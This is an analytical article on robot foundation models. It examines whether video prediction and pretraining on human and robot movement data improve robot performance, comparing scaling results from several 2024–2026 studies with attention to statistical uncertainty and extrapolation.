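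Rhoda AI, a start-up that builds robot systems for industry, has its model forecast video and then converts the forecast into movements. According to Assembly Magazine, the system observes the scene, makes a forecast, carries out the movements and looks again, all within a few hundred milliseconds. Because each forecast has to hold for less than a second, it can be fairly crude. It is harder for the system to cope when a grip slips or a part jams between one look and the next. O'Shei likewise thinks it an open question whether models like Praxis-1 can cope when unexpected contact makes the visual forecast wrong.

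*Large Video Planner*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tests how well such forecasts serve as plans for new tasks. Outside participants wrote 100 requests about their own surroundings, such as pulling out a tissue or opening an outdoor gate. The model's videos showed the task completed 59.3 per cent of the time, against 39.3 per cent for the next-best model. This part of the evaluation graded the videos themselves. A video of a hand opening a gate is a useful plan, but it doesn't show how hard the robot must pull.

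### Does better video prediction make a better robot?

The protein studies are a reason not to take this for granted. Larger versions of V-JEPA 2 were better at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. Averaged over the different actions, the right one was among the model's top five guesses 32.7 per cent of the time with 300 million weights and 38.0 per cent with a billion. But the robot trials all used the billion-weight network, so they don't show whether a model that predicts better also controls a robot better.

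Researchers could directly test whether better video prediction leads to better robot performance by fine-tuning several video models of the same size, pretrained on different amounts of web video, for the same factory job. If the models that predicted web video better also completed the job more often, developers could judge a pretraining run by its video predictions before setting up a robot.

Robots would need to be tested on more than one job. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of vision-language models, general ability correlated with robot performance on one simulated test but not on the other two. Good video prediction should also help more with a job that depends on following moving parts than with one that depends on grip force.

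### Learning physics from video

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video models learn the physical laws behind the videos they are trained on. They used a small simulated world, as other researchers had done with orbits and street maps. Their videos showed coloured balls rolling at a steady speed, colliding or falling. They trained video generators on these from scratch, so that no unknown pretraining data could affect the result. Each model was given the first three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. A program then measured how fast the balls moved in the generated video.

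After training on three million videos of rolling balls, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 for ball sizes and speeds within its training range. That is almost perfect, since the measuring program alone introduces an error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, although the law is simple and the ball just keeps moving at the same speed. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range, which for a medium-sized model was 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and three million videos.

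The models' mistakes show that they were matching new cases to similar training examples. Kang and colleagues trained one model on fast balls rolling in both directions, then showed it a slow ball. It sometimes reversed the ball's direction, apparently because the closest training example was a ball moving the other way. They trained another on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, it turned a blue ball into a blue square or a red square into a ball. By comparing pairs of attributes in this way, they found that the models matched cases first by colour, then size, then speed and finally shape. That order is unfortunate for a robot, which has to grip an object by its shape.

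Video models did better in a third experiment. Its scenes combined a red ball with four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and walls, which fall and knock into each other. Of the 70 possible combinations, the team kept ten for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the generated videos of these new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18 per cent when it had trained on 30, and 10 per cent when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate the two effects. A smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations produced 24 per cent implausible videos, so model size helped here, though it had not helped with speeds outside the training range.

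How much failures outside the training range matter for robots depends on which of the experiments resembles their work. They may matter little for a kitchen robot, which mostly meets familiar things in new arrangements. Web video presumably covers most of the speeds and sizes that a mug can have. But Kang and colleagues point out that speeds, joint positions, camera angles and backgrounds all vary at once in real robotics, so even a huge collection covers the possibilities thinly. They recommend collecting more varied combinations, not just more video. Their models were small and were trained only on simple simulated shapes, so the experiments cannot show how well a generator trained on the whole web would do.

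One finding about video models should apply to any model that learns only from pictures. In some videos, a ball approached a gap almost exactly as wide as the ball, so whether it fit depended on a difference of about one pixel. The model generated a believable but wrong outcome. A robot faces the same problem when its gripper closes around the handle of a mug, and its fingers may also hide the point of contact.

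Video generators have improved a great deal since those experiments. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores models on five physical laws, chosen partly because models of the time often broke them. In their videos, objects moved without a push, changed shape for no reason, passed through each other or floated, and liquids flowed unnaturally. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (November 2025) describes a clip from Google's Veo 3 of a basketball bouncing downstairs that obeys gravity, conserves momentum and shows the ball deforming as it lands.

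A realistic clip of a bouncing basketball is much better than one in which the ball turns into a square, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned a general law, because the web has many videos of bouncing basketballs. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a further doubt, since a generated apple may fall either because the model has captured how the scene works or because the prompt mentioned a falling apple. A fairer test would leave the outcome out of the prompt, change one cause, such as whether the apple's stalk is intact, and check whether the forecast changes.

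Robots are well placed to run this kind of test because their forecasts are based on a movement rather than a description of the result, and a moment later the camera shows whether each forecast was right.

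## Robots pretrained on recorded human and robot movement

Several companies now pretrain robot models on data that records movements as well as pictures: video from wearable cameras with estimates of the wearer's hand positions, recordings from handheld grippers, or logs from robots. This makes pretraining similar to the final task, because in both the model predicts the next movement from a picture and an instruction. In 2026 several teams also pretrained the same model on different amounts of this data and tested each version on a robot, which is the experiment needed to test Levine's claim about scale.

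### Video of human hands

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) pretrained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video. Most of it came from people wearing cameras at home or at work, in nearly 10,000 scenes. Software estimated the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on each hand, then converted these into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand. These labels are weak because the estimates are noisy and no robot made the movements.

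The team fine-tuned the model on five tasks for a two-armed robot with hands of that type, including taking one card from a deck, moving fruit with tongs and drawing liquid into a syringe. They used 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task except rolling up a shirt, for which they used 20.

To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video and gave each the same demonstrations. The average score rose from 0.30 out of 1 at 1,000 hours to 0.71 at 20,000, or roughly 0.095 on average for each doubling of the data. The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean that the robot finished 71 per cent of its attempts. In the task with tongs and fruit, for example, a robot that picks up the tongs but never touches the fruit earns 0.4. The team trained each model twice and ran ten trials of each version on most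 tasks, or about 100 trials for each amount of data. Chance cannot plausibly explain a rise of 0.41, but it could obscure the effect of a single doubling.

The team also tested how well each pretrained model predicted hand movements in 2,000 recordings that it had not trained on. The average squared error followed this formula almost exactly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D in their formula as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense only if D is in thousands of hours. On that reading, the error fell from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, or by about 0.002 with each doubling. Models with lower error also completed more of the robot tasks.

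The choice of labels mattered a great deal. When the team pretrained on wrist movements without finger data, the robot did poorly on every task, often holding tools too loosely or closing its hand too soon. This fits the prediction that a robot cannot learn from pretraining what the data leaves out. It also makes it unlikely that the robot gained merely from seeing more kitchens and workshops.

The model still needed robot data after pretraining on human video. In a further experiment, the team added a middle stage with 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras on 344 tabletop tasks. The model then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and succeeded 88 per cent of the time. Its success rate for unscrewing water bottles was 55 per cent. Models without either the large pretraining or the middle stage failed. The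 middle stage did include other folding movements, so the model was applying a familiar skill to a new object.

XPENG Robotics (2026), in *IronMind*, pretrained models on between 250 and 10,000 hours of egocentric video mixed with recordings from various robots, then fine-tuned each model on a small set of demonstrations from the company's own humanoid. Prediction error again fell by a roughly constant amount each time the pretraining data doubled, but success on six tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions improved much less regularly. The success rate was 5.0 per cent without this pretraining, at most 11.7 per cent for every amount up to 5,000 hours, and 55.0 per cent at 10,000 hours.

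Part of the jump may come from counting only completed tasks. Suppose a task has five steps. A robot that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time will finish the whole task in 8 per cent of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish in 59 per cent. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look sudden when measured on the whole task, whereas EgoScale's partial scores would smooth it out. But to match XPENG's figures in this example, one doubling of the data would have to raise the success rate on each step from about 65 to 89 per cent, which is still abrupt. Repeating the training at 5,000 and 10,000 hours would help show whether the jump is real.

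XPENG's error curve did not predict this, whatever the cause. The company also found that how movements were represented mattered about as much as the last few thousand hours of data. The 10,000-hour model succeeded 55.0 per cent of the time with positions measured from the camera, but only 26.7 per cent with positions measured from the robot's torso, which egocentric video does not show.

*Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, gives the clearest comparison of training with and without human data. To train a humanoid to walk, bend and carry things, the team recorded 500 hours of people doing so while wearing a camera and body trackers, and added several public collections of hand video. They then kept the robot demonstrations fixed and removed the human data one part at a time. In 40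 trials across four tasks, the robot succeeded 25 times with all the human data and 6 times with none. It succeeded 20 times without the public collections but only 9 times without the 500 hours, so the data that matched the robot's job mattered most.

Going from none of the 500 hours to all of them raised the robot's partial score from 59.9 to 80.4, and each of the last two doublings added about four points. The team warns that its fitted curves come from single training runs and do not justify extrapolation. In simulation, removing all the human data lowered success only from 90.0 to 79.4 per cent, so the measured benefit depends heavily on the test.

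### Handheld grippers and unfamiliar homes

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, present a model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data. That was too much to describe by hand, so the team cut it into clips of equal length and had a vision-language model from Alibaba write what changed in each one, such as which object the gripper moved and where it went. The labelling took about two weeks. The robot model gets knowledge from the web both through these descriptions and through Qwen3-VL, the web-trained model it starts from.

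A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of recordings, most of them from Xiaomi's own robots doing household jobs. The model learned to control robot arms and to follow ordinary instructions instead of descriptions.

Because of the cost of computation, the team studied scale with only 20,000 of the gripper hours. They pretrained the same five-billion-weight model on an eighth, a quarter, half or all of these hours, gave every version the same second stage of training, and tested each in homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. A baseline with the web pretraining and the second stage but no gripper data succeeded 26 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 53 per cent with an eighth of the 20,000 hours and 75 per cent with all of them. The last doubling added 6 points. The baseline never managed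 to put away the shoes, while the model trained on all 20,000 hours did so 75 per cent of the time.

This is a good baseline for measuring the value of recorded movement, because both models had the same web knowledge and the same robot data. It does not measure transfer to new tasks, though, because all four tasks were in the second stage and only the homes and objects were new. Larger models also did better on the same data, with 61 per cent at about 2.6 billion weights and 79 per cent at 10.5 billion.

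### From 75 per cent to 99

Increasing the data from an eighth to the full amount, which is three doublings, raised success from 53 to 75 per cent, or about 7.3 points per doubling. At 75 per cent, a shop's robot packing 200 parcels a day would fail on 50 of them, and the shop would probably want at least 99 per cent success. If each doubling kept adding 7.3 points, reaching 99 per cent would take 3.3 more doublings, or about 190,000 hours of gripper data, which is less than twice what Xiaomi already has.

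That sum cannot be right in general, because four more doublings would give the robot a success rate of 104 per cent. A more natural assumption is that each doubling removes the same share of the remaining failures. Xiaomi's failures fell from 47 to 25 per cent over the three doublings, a factor of about 0.81 per doubling. At that rate, cutting failures from 25 per cent to 1 would take another 15.3 doublings, or about 800 million hours. That is eight times the 100 million hours that AgiBot's Yao Maoqing has named as a target for the whole field.

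| Gripper data | Measured success (%) | Same gain per doubling (%) | Same share of failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 hours | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 10,000 hours | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| 20,000 hours | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 100,000 hours | beyond the test | 92 | 85 |
| Hours needed for 99% | | about 190,000 | about 800 million |

Both curves fit the measurements, but their forecasts differ by a factor of about 4,000. More careful testing within the same range would hardly help to choose between them, since they are never more than about two points apart there. Xiaomi does not give the number of trials in this test. Even with 100 trials of each model, chance alone would typically move the difference between two models by about six points, as much as the last doubling added.

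Some failures may also remain however much gripper data is added, similar to the transfer gap in language models. A handheld gripper leaves out the robot's arm and motors, so fixing these failures may require more robot data or better hardware.

### Four new tasks, ten trials each

In a separate test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Xiaomi's finished model on packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box, none of which was in Xiaomi's own robot data. They also fine-tuned π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model, on the same data. With 36 hours of demonstrations in total, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75 per cent of the time and π0.5 40 per cent. With 144 hours, the success rates were 85 and 53 per cent.

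Each model had ten trials per task, 40 in total. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 (75 per cent) and π0.5 in 16 (40 per cent). The 95 per cent Wilson interval, the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well, is 60 to 86 per cent for Xiaomi's model and 26 to 55 per cent for π0.5. These ranges do not overlap, so the overall lead is very unlikely to be luck, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 55 percentage points.

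Results on single tasks are weak evidence, because seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. Xiaomi Robotics' project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), gives the results by task. On box packing, Xiaomi's model succeeded eight times and π0.5 seven, which is no evidence of a difference. On the printer task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent after training on four times as much data, a difference of one trial. The extra demonstrations probably did no harm, but the test was too small to detect whether they helped.

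The intervals also leave out differences between training runs, and they cannot correct for what the models had trained on before. Xiaomi's model had already trained on more than 7,000 hours of data from the company's robots, which probably resemble the test robots more closely than the robots in π0.5's training data do. The result is good evidence that the finished model adapts well, but it doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the gripper data.

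Success rates are lower on hard simulated tests. On RoboDojo, which has more than 42 tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports an average success rate of 13.9 per cent, the best of the ten models compared. The next best reached 8.8 per cent. On the part with open-ended instructions, Xiaomi's model succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time. On RoboCasa365, which uses simulated kitchens, it succeeded on 80.2 per cent of attempts at single skills, 57.1 per cent at combinations of skills it had trained on, and 32.1 per cent at new combinations. The best earlier result on new combinations was 14.9 per cent. Pretraining is therefore associated with a large relative gain on new combinations, but the robot still fails at about two-thirds of them.

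### A hundred tasks without fine-tuning

AgiBot instead tested a model before any fine-tuning on particular tasks. *GE-Act 2.0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a world-action model given 300, 1,200, 5,000 or 30,000 hours in its last stage of training. Each version attempted 100 short tasks, ten times each, on two types of robot, with scenes and objects it had not seen. This gave 1,000 trials per robot and model, far more than the other studies ran, so chance moves the average by only about 1.6 points.

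| Hours in the last stage | Main robot (%) | Second robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| 1,200 | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| 5,000 | 27.3 | 23.5 |
| 30,000 | 44.1 | 31.1 |

The second robot supplied less than 2 per cent of the data, so most of its improvement probably came from recordings of other machines and people. Levine is counting on this kind of transfer between bodies.

All four models started from components that the team had already pretrained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of recorded movements. "300 hours" therefore describes only the last stage of training, and the table probably understates how much worse a model trained on only 300 hours in total would be. The team also did not give every model the same amount of computation. It trained each one for one pass through its data or until the budget ran out, so the models with more data probably trained for longer. On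 the main robot, each doubling of the data added about 2.5 points up to 5,000 hours and 6.5 points after that, and longer training could explain some of the difference.

The hours of data varied widely between skills, and success rates followed them closely. The corpus had 824 hours of wiping and 65 of sweeping, and the main robot succeeded at wiping 76.7 per cent of the time and at sweeping 3.3 per cent. The corpus had about 16 hours of zips, and neither robot opened or closed one in 240 attempts. Across 19 groups of skills, ten times as many hours went with about seven times the odds of success, equivalent to a rise from 10 per cent to about 44. This is only a correlation, since some skills are harder than others, and it resembles the one between how often a thing appears in web pictures and how well CLIP recognises it. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap between wiping and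 sweeping, because the movements are similar.

Testing the model without fine-tuning was not the same as testing it zero-shot, because most of the skills were already in its training data, even though the objects and rooms were new.

### When human data hurts

In *UniWAM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of robot data from 250 to 5,000 hours and trained each model with and without a matching amount of human video. They tested the models in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with heights, backgrounds and stray objects that differed from training. With less than about 1,000 hours of robot data, adding human video made the models perform worse. Above that it helped, and the benefit grew with the amount of data.

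The team suggests that a model trained on little data cannot overcome the difference between a hand and a gripper, while one trained on more can learn what the two have in common. The theory of transfer is consistent with this, since pretraining can do harm when two tasks share few features. Buying human video may therefore be a mistake for a small company with only a few hundred hours of data from its own robots, unless it starts from a model that someone else has pretrained on far more.

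At full scale, most of the improvement came from the robot recordings. Averaged over the familiar and altered conditions, the success rate was 46 per cent without this pretraining, 68 per cent with robot recordings alone and 71 per cent with human video as well. Adding questions and answers about pictures raised it by another 0.4 points, which is too little to interpret.

### Tight tolerances

None of these studies says much about factory work, where a part may have to fit within a few millimetres. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how quickly failures fall with more demonstrations as the tolerance tightens. They worked in simulation, with one standard learning method and no broad pretraining, on pushing a peg into a hole, stacking blocks and rolling a ball at a target. Failures followed a power law:

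failure rate = k × N^a

Here N is the number of demonstrations, and k and a are fitted constants. When the hole was 10 millimetres wider than the peg, a was −0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. When it was 4 millimetres wider, a was −0.19, and halving the failures took about 38 times as many.

The researchers also fitted a limit, 2.35 millimetres for their standard set-up, at which the required number of demonstrations becomes infinite. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised this limit to 3.85 millimetres. Training on demonstrations that went straight for the hole, without small corrections at the entrance, lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. At tight tolerances, a better camera or cleaner demonstrations may therefore help more than a much larger collection.

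The study concerns task data, and pretraining might shift the whole curve. Xiaomi's rate of 19 per cent fewer failures per doubling is between the two peg results, but it came from household tidying, where a shoe can land several centimetres off and still count as put away. The forecasts in the earlier table may hold for a shop robot that drops parcels into a bin, but they are probably optimistic for one that fits batteries into phones.

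### Who ran the tests

Nvidia, Xiaomi, XPENG, Alibaba and AgiBot each tested their own models on tasks they chose. *UniWAM* comes mostly from universities, together with a company. Self-testing matters most when a company compares its model with a competitor's, because it knows how to get the best from its own. It matters less for comparisons between 5,000 and 10,000 hours of the same data, where the design, robot and evaluators are the same. But a company that sells robots or models benefits from showing that performance rises with more data, and it might never publish a result in which performance levelled off.

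Several of the largest claims come from company announcements. Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, presented GEN-0 in November 2025 as a model that improves predictably with more physical data. *UniWAM* describes it as learning from recordings made with handheld grippers. Generalist announced GEN-1 in 2026, with "mastery" promised in the title. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics announced a scaling law covering a million hours. XPENG's result is a reason to check whether such curves plot prediction error or completed tasks.

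Physical Intelligence made a more useful comparison in its "Robot Olympics", which used household challenges proposed by Benjie Holson. The company took its general model and a model with web pretraining but no robot pretraining, and fine-tuned both on a little data for each challenge. The second model did much worse. Like Xiaomi's baseline, this comparison separates the value of recorded movement from the value of web knowledge. But it compares only one amount of robot pretraining with none, so it does not show whether ten times as much would help further.

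Teams usually test robots on tasks that appeared somewhere in training. Nvidia, XPENG and Alibaba fine-tuned on demonstrations of the test tasks or similar ones, Xiaomi's second training stage included its household tasks, and AgiBot's data covered most of the skills it tested. This is consistent with the first part of Levine's claim, which is only that a robot will need less task data. But it leaves open whether the models have learned something general about objects and forces, or mainly a large stock of movements that they can adapt.

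### How the gains compare with language

The average gain per doubling varies widely between the robot studies:

| Study | Range of data (hours) | Change in score (%) | Average points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale*, partial credit | 1,000 to 20,000 | 30 to 71 | 9.5 |
| *UniWAM*, simulated | 250 to 5,000 | 35 to 67 | 7.4 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, new homes | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53 to 75 | 7.3 |
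| *GE-Act 2.0*, main robot | 300 to 30,000 | 17 to 44 | 4.1 |
| Xu and colleagues at Alibaba, partial credit | 25 to 500 | 64 to 80 | 3.7 |

More data helped over every range tested. The pattern resembles the one for images, where accuracy also rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of pictures grew tenfold. These averages are not a ranking, because doubling the data raises scores more easily on an easy task in the middle of the scale than on a hard one.

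For language, researchers usually fit a power law to prediction error, in which each doubling removes a fixed fraction of the error above some floor. The robot studies fitted a logarithm, in which each doubling removes a fixed amount. A logarithm has to fail eventually. The formula in *UniWAM* is

L = 0.03205 − 0.00302 × ln(D)

with D in hours, and it reaches zero at about 40,000 hours, less than half of what Xiaomi has collected. Over a short range the two forms are nearly indistinguishable. A power law drawn through the first and last points of EgoScale's curve gives an error at 4,000 hours within 3 per cent of the logarithm's. The robot studies cover an 8-fold to 100-fold range of data, and language researchers have checked their laws over far wider ones.

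Hernandez's team could also state the value of pretraining for language models as an amount of task data, because it tested many amounts of Python. Robotics lacks such a measurement because the robot teams varied the pretraining and mostly kept the task data fixed. To measure the value of human video this way, a team would have to fine-tune a pretrained model and an unpretrained one on perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrations of the same job, with enough trials at each point to tell the two apart.
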